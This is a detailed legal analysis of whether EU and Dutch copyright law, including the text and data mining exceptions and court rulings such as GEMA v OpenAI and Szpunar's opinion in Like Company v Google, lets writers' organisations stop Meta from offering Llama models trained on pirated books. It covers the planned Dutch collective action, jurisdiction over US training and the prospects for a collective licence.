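The Munich Regional Court ruled on this in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German collective management organisation for music, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", in answer to simple questions. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset, and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write. The court rejected both arguments. It found that the models' parameters contained the memorised lyrics and that this was a reproduction,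 even though the lyrics existed there only as numerical values. It also found that the chatbot's answers were further reproductions, for which OpenAI was responsible.

The Munich judges accepted that the text and data mining exception allows a company to copy texts to prepare a dataset. They did not apply the exception to the memorised lyrics, because keeping a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information from it. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal when it was issued.

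A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator, holding that a model which does not store the pictures from its training data is not an infringing copy of them. A Dutch court could easily disregard that ruling because it concerned a British statute and a different kind of model, but the two courts still disagree, and only the CJEU can settle the question for the EU.

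The Munich court's reasoning depends on memorisation, so it would probably help only a few very well-known Dutch writers. For them it could be valuable, because a copy inside the model goes wherever the model goes, including the Netherlands. The passages need not be long, since the CJEU held in *Infopaq* (2009) that eleven words can be enough if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

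### The two exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market (Directive 2019/790) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. The Netherlands added both exceptions to its copyright act, the Auteurswet, in June 2021.

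| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Article 3 of the directive; Article 15n of the Auteurswet | Article 4 of the directive; Article 15o of the Auteurswet |
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
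| Can a rightholder refuse? | No, not even by contract | Yes, with an express rights reservation |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for research, with appropriate security | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |

Meta cannot use the research exception, even though it employs many researchers. Under the directive, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Meta therefore needs the general exception, which requires lawful access to the texts and no valid reservation of rights.

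Courts must also apply the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties and limits every exception. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightholder. In practice, a judge can use the test to justify reading an exception narrowly when a broad reading would seriously harm authors.

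### Is training a form of text and data mining?

The directive was adopted more than three years before ChatGPT was released, when the standard example of text mining was a researcher searching thousands of medical articles for a pattern that no reader would notice. Opponents of a broad reading say that training is different because developers want the model to absorb how people write, rather than to learn anything about the novels themselves. The aim, they say, is to produce more text, some of which competes with the novels.

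Supporters point to the definition, which includes any automated analysis that yields patterns and correlations. Training does consist of finding correlations between fragments of text, whatever the company does with them later.

The supporters seem to have the better case, mainly because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations under Article 4 of the copyright directive. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training.

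German courts have taken a similar view in a case about the step before training. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions, which others used to train image generators. To check whether each description matched its picture, LAION's software downloaded the images, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's site. Kneschke sued. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, because LAION offered its dataset to researchers free of charge. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the outcome on 10 December 2025 and found that the general exception also covered the download. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

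Kneschke complained only about the download for the check, so neither court had to rule on training a model. The appeal ruling still helps Meta, since it extends the general exception to someone building a dataset for AI. It helps little with pirated books, because LAION took the picture from a website anyone could visit.

### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

The case that brought generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg began with an article on a news site run by Like Company, a Hungarian firm. The company's sites are free to read and earn money from advertising. The article, published in July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, for a summary. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer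 included the dimensions of a pool and critics' objections that were not in the article.

Like Company sued Google in Budapest over Gemini's training and its answers. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the CJEU, two of them about whether training reproduces the texts and, if so, whether Article 4 of the directive permits this.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer those two questions because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The company had also relied on the press publishers' right, a separate right for news publishers that covers only the "online use" of their publications, and he did not consider training a form of online use. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, an earlier commentary on the reference, had called the exception "the billion-euro question" and its connection with the facts of the case "spurious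 at best".

Szpunar then answered the questions anyway, for completeness. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his view that, as a general rule, a company may use protected works for training without permission under the text and data mining exception. He based this on the exception's wording, context and purpose, and found that the three-step test did not call for a different reading. He cautioned that on the hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only", which he might refine in later cases.

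Writers have most reason to dispute Szpunar's treatment of the three-step test. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Thibault Schrepel, who writes about competition law, listed every claim in the opinion about how the market works. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Those two admissions could support a finding that free training conflicts with the normal exploitation of a book, but Szpunar found no such conflict and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders.

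Szpunar also wrote that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs, meaning the time and money spent finding each rightholder and agreeing on terms. These costs would be a weaker reason for free use if Lira could offer Meta one licence for many thousands of Dutch texts. He seems to have been open to such an arrangement, since he wrote that a tariff may be preferable to separate deals where transaction costs are high.

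Another of his premises was that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Meta made the same point in California against the market dilution theory that Judge Chhabria found persuasive. European writers who use that theory in the three-step test are likely to meet resistance.

The opinion does not bind the CJEU, though its judges often follow their Advocates General. The judges have begun to deliberate and have announced no date for a judgment. If they accept the Advocate General's advice on admissibility, they will not rule on training, and his analysis of it will remain a non-binding opinion. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had urged the Court to be cautious with this case, so some independent scholars might welcome a narrow judgment. A binding answer would then have to come from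 another dispute. A Dutch court that hears Lira's claim could refer its own questions to the CJEU, with facts about training much better suited to a ruling than those in this case.

### Books from shadow libraries

The points above favour Meta on training in general, but the Dutch organisations do not need to win that argument, because both exceptions require lawful access to the work. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give subscriptions, open licences and freely available web pages as examples of lawful access, and a pirated copy of a novel on LibGen fits none of these.

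Szpunar set the same limit. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports his condition that companies training models may not harvest manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection measures. So even an adviser who thinks the exception generally covers training would not extend it to the conduct that Lira wants to bring before the court.

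The word "manifestly" gives a company some leeway. A crawler that visits billions of web pages will pick up some pirated texts that somebody posted on an ordinary site, and the company may have had no way to notice. Meta could perhaps argue this about stray copies in Common Crawl, but hardly about LibGen, which some of its own staff knew to be pirated.

Older CJEU rulings also support the writers, and two of the most important came from the Netherlands. Until 2014 the Dutch government maintained that people could download music and films for private use even from an illegal source. The CJEU rejected that view in *ACI Adam*, holding that the private copying exception cannot cover copies from unlawful sources, although the exception's text did not mention the source. One of its reasons was that the Dutch rule would encourage the circulation of pirated works. In *Filmspeler*, in 2017, the court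 also refused to apply the exception for temporary copies to people who streamed pirated films through a media player. Lira would start from a better position than the rightholders in those cases, because the mining exceptions themselves require lawful access.

Article 4 of the directive covers "lawfully accessible works", and Meta could argue that, read literally, this includes any novel on sale in bookshops, wherever Meta got its copy. That reading would remove most of the condition's meaning, since nearly every pirated book is also for sale somewhere. The argument is even weaker under the Dutch provision, Article 15o, which requires the person doing the mining to have lawful access.

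The European exception sets separate conditions for purpose and access, and a company must meet both. The purpose of the download would therefore not be enough to protect Meta, although it was enough before Judge Chhabria. Judge Alsup came closer to the European rule when he treated the pirated library separately from the later training, but the European rule is stricter. Without lawful access, the exception covers neither the download nor the copies Meta made from it during training.

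A Dutch judge who reached the organisations' argument on lawful access would therefore very probably accept it. Meta's better defence is that it did the copying in the United States. Szpunar discussed training outside the EU separately, and the question concerns the powers of a Dutch court.

Even if writers and publishers won on this point, Meta could still use the same books lawfully by buying them. A company that owns a printed novel has lawful access to it, and Article 4 does not require a fee for mining. If the American authors are right about Project Vellum, Meta has already switched to buying and scanning books. To stop that in Europe, writers and publishers need the exception's other condition, the rights reservation.

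### How a rightholder can object

A rights reservation must be express and "appropriate". For texts on the internet, the directive gives the example of machine-readable means, which an automated program can recognise. The most common method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator states which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may copy which parts of the site. For printed books, the recitals mention contracts and unilateral declarations. Since late 2024, Penguin Random House has included a sentence on its copyright pages that reserves its books from the European exception. Such a notice should make it unlawful to scan and mine the book in the EU without a licence, but older editions sold second-hand do not have one.

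On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that a group of Dutch publishers had not sufficiently reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a company that scans news sites and sends its clients overviews of relevant articles. The publishers, including DPG Media, one of the country's two large newspaper groups, had sued HowardsHome, which relied on the exception in Article 15o. They argued that they had reserved their rights, but their robots.txt files blocked only a few named AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and not HowardsHome's. The court therefore allowed HowardsHome to use the exception.

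This was a first-instance ruling about a news monitoring service, and other courts might be less strict. But it is the closest Dutch precedent, and under it publishers must either block all crawlers or keep blocking new ones by name. On this reasoning, a newspaper that blocked only OpenAI's GPTBot in 2023 would not have reserved its rights against Meta.

Two German courts disagreed about another common form of objection, a ban written in ordinary language in a website's terms of use. The stock photo agency in Kneschke's case had banned automated programs this way, in English. The Regional Court was inclined to accept the ban as machine-readable, since modern AI can interpret ordinary sentences. The Higher Regional Court did not accept it, because LAION had made its copy in 2021 and Kneschke had not shown that the software of that time could read such a clause.

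KIberblick reports that Szpunar took a fairly generous position between these two. He regarded robots.txt as a valid method, along with Google-Extended, a signal with which a site can refuse training by Google. Even a clause in the terms of use could be enough, if current crawlers reliably understand it. The same clause may therefore be worthless against a copy from 2021 but valid against one from 2026. This condition favours writers in the future, since any company that builds a leading language model will find it hard to maintain that its software cannot understand such a clause.

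Rightholders must also be able to find out whether a company respected their objection. Szpunar referred them to the summary of training data that developers must publish under the AI Act. In the European Commission's template for that summary, developers list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text. They don't have to list individual titles, so a novelist will almost certainly not find her book there, though a large newspaper may find its domain.

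### News articles that anyone could read

The argument about shadow libraries does little to help journalists. A company that copies a free-to-read article from a newspaper's site has lawful access to it, so the exception would apply unless the rights holder had validly reserved its rights.

Most older articles probably carried no reservation when they were copied. The Common Crawl pages in Llama 1 dated from 2017 to 2020, before Dutch law included the text and data mining exception or a way to opt out of it. Many newspapers started to block AI crawlers only after OpenAI announced the name of its crawler in August 2023. It is unclear whether a reservation that a newspaper added in 2022 would apply to a page that Common Crawl copied in 2019 and Meta used for training in 2023. A court might look at each act of copying separately, which would favour the newspaper, or it might find it unreasonable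 to make a developer check billions of saved pages against new objections.

A freelance reporter may own the copyright in her article, but the newspaper controls the website and its robots.txt file. If the publisher leaves the site open to AI crawlers, by oversight or in the hope of a deal, she has no simple way to object in a form that crawlers can detect. She could put a sentence under her article, if the editors let her, and hope that a court follows Szpunar on plain-language reservations.

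Rightsholders have a more promising case over articles behind a paywall. Szpunar does not allow companies to get round technical protection, so a crawler that defeats a paywall has no lawful access, and the article is treated much like a pirated novel. But some newspaper sites send the complete article to every browser and then cover it with a request to subscribe. A crawler that only saves the text receives the whole article without having to bypass that request. Lawyers could dispute whether such a weak barrier counts as technical protection.

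Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly consent to a chatbot's use of them. That argument concerned the answers of a chatbot that fetches articles when someone asks a question. A company does not need consent for training as long as the exception applies, so the absence of implied consent does not help journalists against training. The press publishers' right would not help them either, if Szpunar is correct that training is not an online use.

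The NVJ therefore demonstrated for a payment that its members probably could not win in court for most of their openly published work. They may still be paid if Meta settles the claim about books by agreeing to a licence that covers all kinds of text.

### Is the right to refuse worth anything?

The European compromise rests on the idea that authors who can refuse can also ask for money. Schrepel thinks this is wrong, at least for the press. He mainly disputes Szpunar's claim that his approach "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. A chatbot provider that loses one newspaper can use another, but a newspaper that blocks Google's crawlers may disappear from the search engine that brings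 it most of its readers. The same crawlers collect pages for both search and chatbots, as Szpunar noted elsewhere in the opinion.

Schrepel found 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. None of the other 16 cited a competition authority, although five had examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel grants that an unsourced claim may well be true, and several of these are standard economics.

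This criticism concerns chatbot answers, and only half of it applies to training. Newspapers do not depend on Meta for search traffic, so they can block its AI crawler and lose little. Google-Extended also lets a site refuse training and stay in the search results. But the point about replaceability is even stronger for training. A chatbot needs somebody's report to explain this morning's cabinet crisis, whereas Meta can train a model without any particular writer's work. A writer who reserves her rights on her own will be left out of the dataset and receive nothing.

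Others think the law already gives authors too much. In *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, the Kraków economist Bartłomiej Biga argues for wide mining rights. He says that countries that restrict mining lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. He regards the European opt-out as a reasonable compromise, although it gives up some of the economic growth that an unrestricted exception could bring. He acknowledges that no arrangement suits everyone, because easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for those who own it.

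The worry about small languages is worth taking seriously despite the funding. If Dutch rightholders reserved all their rights and licensed nothing, models would probably become somewhat worse at Dutch, which would hurt Dutch users. But that is an argument against refusing to license, and the organisations behind the protest say they want to license.

Biga also argues that authors keep their rights over output and can still act against a model that reproduces their work. This protects songwriters whose lyrics a model reproduces word for word, as in the Munich case, but not novelists whose books Llama cannot reproduce, even if Meta used the full text.

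## Can a Dutch court act against Meta, and what would a win bring?

A Dutch court can very probably hear Lira's case against Meta. It is much less certain that the court could grant what Lira wants, because Meta trained its models in the United States and Dutch copyright law normally covers only what happens in the Netherlands. Even if Lira won completely, writers would not receive any money directly from the case, because Lira does not plan to ask for damages.

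### The planned claim

Lira would bring the case, with the Auteursbond and the NVJ behind it. On the campaign's site, Lira, Auteursbond and NVJ describe two requests to the court:

- a declaration that training language models on works from shadow libraries was unlawful and still is
- a ban on Meta offering language models that it trained partly on such works

Dutch lawyers call this an *ideële* claim, a claim in principle. The claimant asks the court to rule that a practice is unlawful and to stop it, but not to award money. Granting both requests would not oblige Meta to disclose which texts it used or to negotiate a licence, both of which the writers demonstrated for. In late October 2026 the organisers were still preparing the case.

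The ban is easier to connect to Dutch law than the declaration because it concerns products that people in the Netherlands can use now. The declaration is mainly about what Meta did on its own computers.

### How a collective action works

The WAMCA has governed Dutch collective actions since 2020. It lets an organisation claim damages for a whole group, which was impossible before, and in return it sets stricter conditions for the organisations that sue. A case goes through these steps:

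1. **Talks.** The organisation must first try to reach an agreement with the defendant. The demand letter of February 2026 should be enough.
2. **Summons and registration.** Within two days of serving the summons, the organisation must enter the case in a public central register. A summons against Meta would therefore become public almost at once.
3. **Waiting period.** For three months, which the court can extend to six, other organisations can bring their own claims over the same events. If several do, the court appoints one of them to lead the case.
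4. **Admissibility.** The court decides whether the organisation may sue for this group, and whether a collective case makes more sense than individual ones.
5. **Opting out.** Members of the group get at least a month to withdraw. The judgment binds everyone in the group who lives in the Netherlands and does nothing. People who live abroad generally have to opt in.
6. **Settlement talks and judgment.** The court can give the parties time to negotiate before it rules on whether Meta broke the law.

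A novelist living in Utrecht could be bound by a case without knowing about it, while a Dutch translator living in Berlin would have to sign up to take part.

Admissibility is often the hardest step. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court threw out a privacy case against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce because the claimant, The Privacy Collective, had not shown that it was representative. It had about 75,000 clicks on a support button on its website but had not recorded who clicked. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal let the case continue in 2024. Lira's campaign avoids this problem by collecting names and email addresses and by offering non-authors a separate button.

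The organisers call these statements of support essential, which is probably a slight exaggeration. Lira already manages rights for thousands of authors, and the two other organisations have members of their own. The signatures would help most with freelancers who belong to none of the three. Lira could not use the signatures to license the signers' texts to Meta.

The court can waive the WAMCA's detailed requirements on governance, funding and expertise if an organisation sues for an idealistic purpose and has a very limited financial interest, or if the nature of the claim justifies it. The organisation must still be representative, and it cannot claim damages.

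Meta could object that Lira has a considerable financial interest, because it wants to run the licence it hopes will follow. The objection seems fair, but Lira might not need the lighter rules. Dutch collective management organisations already work under public supervision and have to account for their money, so Lira could probably meet the full requirements.

The waiting period carries a different risk. The register exists partly so that others can decide whether to sue the same defendant over the same events. A foundation backed by a commercial litigation funder could file a damages claim alongside Lira's. This would put more pressure on Meta, but the court might choose that foundation to lead, and a funder that wants a return on its money may care little about a lasting licence.

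The case would probably take years, and a final judgment for Lira before 2030 would be quick. The Privacy Collective served its summons in August 2020, and it took almost four years to settle whether it could sue. If the Dutch judges refer questions to the CJEU, that will add well over a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* shows nineteen months between the referral and the Advocate General's opinion in the Hungarian case against Google.

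### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Another Dutch organisation got a court order against Meta in less than a month, in a case about the Facebook and Instagram feeds. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user. Meta offered one, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them.

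Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the extract of the summons for the central register, names three defendants:

- Facebook Netherlands B.V., at the address where the writers later protested, which supports the sale of advertising
- Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook and Instagram in Europe
- Meta Platforms Inc., the American parent company

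Bits of Freedom wrote to all three companies on 1 August 2025. The lawyers talked on 20 August, without result, and the Dutch and American companies never gave a substantive response. Bits of Freedom served its summons on 8 September, and the hearing was planned for two weeks later. On 2 October the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice in place. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that such questions belong with the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts.

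To show that it was representative, Bits of Freedom cited its long record on digital rights, its place in a magazine's ranking of influential interest groups, and the support of organisations such as Amnesty International and the Dutch consumers' association. It did not offer a list of signatures. It also relied on the lighter rules for claims in principle. Lira could offer similar evidence, and it has a more direct relationship with the people it wants to represent.

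Jurisdiction should not be a serious obstacle either. Under EU rules, a claimant can sue a company in the country where it is established, and can sometimes add closely connected claims against companies from other member states. A claimant can also sue where the harm occurs. Dutch procedural law has comparable rules for companies from outside the EU.

Facebook Netherlands gives Lira a local defendant, but a weak one, because it supports advertising sales and probably had nothing to do with Llama. Harm in the Netherlands is a better basis for jurisdiction. In December 2025 the CJEU ruled that an Amsterdam court could hear a collective action against Apple over an App Store that Apple had designed for the Dutch market. Under Meta's licence for Llama, Meta Platforms Ireland licenses the model to users in the European Economic Area, so a European company offers it to Dutch users, wherever its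 parent trained it.

Lira cannot simply copy this fast procedure, though. Bits of Freedom used summary proceedings, in which a judge orders provisional measures in urgent cases, and its case was urgent because the Dutch general election was only weeks away. Lira would struggle to show urgency after waiting more than seven months since sending its demand letter, and a judge cannot give a declaration in such proceedings. Bits of Freedom also asked only for changes to menus and settings, whereas Lira wants Meta to withdraw language models. Above all, the unlawful conduct in the feeds case took place on Dutch users' phones, so Meta could not argue that it had happened in America.

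### The training took place in the United States

A court that can hear a case must still decide which country's law applies. For copyright, the EU's Rome II regulation applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, so a writer who invokes Dutch copyright gets Dutch law. But Dutch copyright covers only copying in the Netherlands, not a book that Meta copied onto an American server. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025), on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, explains that the law of the place where the training happened will normally govern it.

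This is Meta's best defence, and it recently worked in Canada. On 24 November 2026 the Federal Court struck out *Clare v Meta*, a proposed class action by Kerry Clare and three other authors, because the copying and training for Llama had happened in the United States. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta made the same argument at a hearing in October.

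Canadian courts have not ruled out hearing such cases. Eleven days before the ruling in *Clare*, Ontario's highest court let a case by news publishers against OpenAI proceed. According to the law firm Cassels, a lower court in Ontario had found a sufficient connection with the province. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had taken material from or through Canada, and that it sent protected material back into the country, either in answers or because the model itself was an infringing copy. The ruling was about whether the court could hear the case, so the publishers still have to prove these allegations. A Dutch claim would also need to involve something that happens in the Netherlands.

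Lira could ask a Dutch court to judge the American training under American law, as the Munich Regional Court did on 31 July 2026. That court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the decision the first European ruling that training wholly outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The court ordered Suno to stop copying six musical works for training in the United States and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets €250,000 penalty per breach*.

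The ruling looks encouraging for Lira, which is the same kind of organisation as GEMA, but two parts of the reasoning are hard to transfer to a Dutch case against Meta. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that the court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a German statute that only collecting societies can use. Dutch law does not seem to have an equivalent. The second problem is fair use, a defence the Munich judges rejected because Suno's songs closely resembled the originals, even when users had typed in little more than the lyrics and a style. They distinguished the case from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the authors had not shown this kind of copying in the output.

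If a Dutch court applied American law to Llama, it would consider the same company, the same downloads and much the same models as Judge Chhabria, who ruled for Meta. It would not have to follow him, and Lira could cite Judge Alsup on the pirated library. But Lira would give up its strongest argument, the European condition of lawful access, and rely on American law, under which Meta has already won once. The Munich judgment is also open to appeal.

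Lira's first request therefore looks vulnerable. A court might limit the declaration to training in the Netherlands or the EU, and Meta could accept that declaration in full and still not have broken the law. Lira's case would be stronger if it found that some copying took place in Europe. Many of the researchers behind the first Llama worked at Meta's Paris laboratory, so somebody may have copied pirated books in France, but French law would govern those copies. If Meta uploaded pieces of books to torrent users in the Netherlands, Dutch law might apply to the uploading, but that would not make the training unlawful.

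The CJEU has not resolved the problem. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) discussed training outside the EU only in the part he considered hypothetical. He concluded that the European rules can apply to a chatbot that retrieves press articles while answering a question, and that this is consistent with territoriality. That conclusion concerns a service to users in Europe, as does Lira's second request.

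### Why Lira targets the models on offer in Europe

Meta offers its models to people in the Netherlands, and a Dutch court can judge that conduct under Dutch law. It is harder to explain why offering them is unlawful. Copyright lets an author stop others from copying or distributing her book, but it does not automatically let her stop the sale of everything made with the help of an unlawful copy. If a cook learns recipes from a pirated cookbook, the publisher can object to the pirated copy but cannot stop the restaurant from selling the dishes.

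The most conventional answer is that the model contains the book. If it does, anyone who downloads the model to a computer in the Netherlands makes a copy of the book there, and Meta supplies that copy. The Munich court accepted this theory for song lyrics in OpenAI's models, and again for musical works in versions of Suno's model on German servers.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how the theory can fail. Getty, a stock photo agency, sued in London partly over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped that part during the trial because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. Getty then relied on a British rule against importing infringing copies, which applies even to copies made abroad. The judge accepted that an "article" under this rule could be intangible, such as a downloaded model, but she rejected the claim because the model did not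 store Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

Lira would face the same obstacle with most Dutch books, because Llama has memorised so little of ordinary novels. The theory also fits badly with a collective action, which requires group members to have similar interests. If the outcome depends on how much of each book a model has memorised, Meta will argue that the court must examine the books one by one.

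A broader theory would treat training a model and offering it as a single act. EAPIL's *French Report on the Applicable Law to Generative AI Models* (2026) summarises a study that defends it. On this theory, training has no purpose apart from the service that follows, so a court should look at where the whole process has its effects, not where the servers are. That could lead the court to apply the law of the country where the company offers the model. Dutch law would then apply to the use of every pirated book, whether or not the model memorised it.

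Judges have some reason to find this theory attractive, because without it any company could avoid European copyright law by renting computers in a country with weaker rules and then selling the result to Europeans. Szpunar raised the connection between training and output at the hearing in March 2026, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*, although his written opinion deals with them in separate parts. But the theory would change the law quite a lot, because each country would apply its own copyright law to the same training run in California, and a company would have to satisfy the strictest law or stay out of that country's market.

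An Advocate General's opinion in a Dutch dispute over an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts might make enforcement a little easier. The manuscripts are still in copyright in the Netherlands but not in some other countries. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that the Advocate General seemed to consider where people can access a work, and not only which countries a website targets. According to the post, this could help against models trained outside the EU. The difference is probably small for Meta, because it openly offers its products to Dutch users. Lira still has to show that those products contain or use the books in a way that Dutch law forbids.

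### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act seems to offer a way round this problem. The law firm Hannes Snellman says the Act places a general duty on providers of general-purpose models to comply with EU copyright law, besides the duties on rights reservations and training summaries. Recital 106 implies that this applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, even if it trained the model entirely elsewhere. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under laxer rules.

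A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own. The binding text, Article 53, requires a *policy* to comply with EU copyright law, which applies only within the EU. One could therefore argue that a company complies with that law by training in California. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat the recital's purpose, but the argument is not absurd. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) describes a conflict between the EU's ambition to set world standards for AI and the territorial nature of copyright, which leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about their position.

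Lira would also have to show that private organisations can enforce the duty. Under Dutch law, breaching a statutory duty can be an unlawful act if the duty protects the claimant's interests. The Amsterdam court's order in the feeds case suggests that a Dutch judge will enforce an EU regulation at the request of an interest group, even when the Commission supervises the same company. But the duty to offer an unprofiled feed is much more concrete than a duty to have a copyright policy.

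Timing is also a problem. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. These include Llama 4 and every earlier Llama model. Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer came out later and get no such delay, but nobody has yet shown that Meta trained them on pirated books. The delay will probably have ended by the time a court rules, so this objection may no longer apply if Meta still offers the old models.

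Meta could not use compliance with the AI Act as a defence against a copyright claim. The Munich judges held in the Suno case that a company can meet its duties under the Act and still be liable for copyright infringement.

For now, a ban on every model that Meta trained partly on pirated books seems less likely than not, even if the court is certain the books were pirated. Lira would need a court to accept the single-process theory or a generous reading of the AI Act, and no court has yet accepted either for books. A narrower ban on models shown to contain particular Dutch works seems much more achievable.

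### What a ban would do to Llama and its successors

Llama is hard to withdraw because Meta has let people download it. A ban could force Meta to remove the affected versions from its site and stop supplying them to Dutch users. It could not retrieve the copies that companies, universities and hobbyists already have, or the many adapted versions that others have put online. These users and developers would not be parties to the case. But if the court held that the model itself contains protected books, Dutch companies that run Llama would have reason to worry about their own copies.

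A Dutch ban on offering the models might apply only in the Netherlands. The organisers demanded in February that Meta stop offering them in Europe, but a court that bases its jurisdiction on harm in the Netherlands can normally deal only with that harm. The Munich court's ban on offering Suno's model was also limited to Germany. Meta would probably not find such a restriction technically difficult. Its Llama 4 licence already doesn't allow people and companies based in the EU to use the model directly, though they can use products that others build with it.

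A Dutch judge who finds the offering unlawful can still refuse to ban it if compelling public interests require people to tolerate it, though the injured party keeps its right to compensation. Judges rarely refuse a ban on this ground, and it would be hard to describe an assistant in WhatsApp as a compelling public interest when there are so many other assistants. Meta might have a better case if Dutch hospitals or public services had come to depend on Llama.

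The larger problem for Lira is that AI models become outdated quickly. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so if the final judgment comes in 2030, Meta may lose nothing by withdrawing the model. The American authors in PayAuthors' report allege that Meta trained Muse Spark on scanned printed books. If they are right, a ban on models trained on shadow libraries would not apply to Muse Spark, unless Meta also trained it on the older data.

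Lira would have to find out whether it had, and the words "trained partly on" are open to dispute. AI companies commonly use an existing model to select or write training text for the next one. If a version of Llama trained on LibGen wrote exercises for Muse, Lira would argue that Meta had trained Muse partly on pirated books. A judge might find the connection too remote, particularly if the exercises contained nothing recognisable from any book. That decision could determine whether the ban affects Meta's current business or only its older models.

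### Money would need another case or a settlement

Jensma, the NVJ board member, expected that proving Meta had broken the law would take an expensive and endlessly slow case, and that determining the damage would take a second, equally laborious one. Alternatively, he wrote, Meta might back down and settle for "100 million or so", which he thought would not solve the problem. He gave no basis for the figure, which seems to be an offhand guess.

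His description of the court route does not quite match Lira's plan. The second stage he had in mind, the *schadestaatprocedure*, is for cases where a court has ordered a defendant to pay damages but has not set the amount. Lira will not ask for such an order, so its case would end with the declaration and the ban. A writer who wanted compensation would have to start a new case, or another organisation would have to bring one for a group.

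The declaration would make that second case easier, because the writers could rely on the finding that Meta acted unlawfully. They would still have to show that Meta used their particular books and how much money they lost as a result. Dutch law has no equivalent of American statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of loss. Dutch courts often base damages on the fee that the infringer should have paid for a licence, but that fee is hard to establish when nobody has ever sold such a licence for Dutch novels.

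A Dutch claim for damages generally expires five years after the victim learns of the damage and who caused it. Meta's use of LibGen became widely known in early 2025, so some writers' claims could expire in 2030, perhaps before Lira's case is over. Lira could probably prevent this by sending Meta a letter that formally reserves the writers' rights.

By leaving out damages, Lira can ask for the lighter rules and avoid calculating the losses of thousands of writers whose books Meta may have used. But damages are usually what companies fear most in a lawsuit, so Meta would risk less by letting the case run. A settlement could still include money for past use, because the parties can agree on things that Lira never asked the court to award.

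## What would a collective licence contain, and what would it pay?

The campaign has published a list of subjects that a collective licence should settle, but no price. Judging by what AI companies and public institutions have paid elsewhere, a Dutch author could receive between a few tens of euros and a few thousand per book, and the lower end seems much more likely. Lira would need clear permission from thousands of writers to license their texts for training, and it probably does not have that yet.

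### The five subjects on the organisers' list

Lira, Auteursbond and NVJ want the licence to contain agreements on:

- prior permission for the use of texts
- fair and appropriate payment for freelance writers
- transparency about the texts, datasets and AI models
- the purposes and conditions of the use
- reporting, checks and compliance

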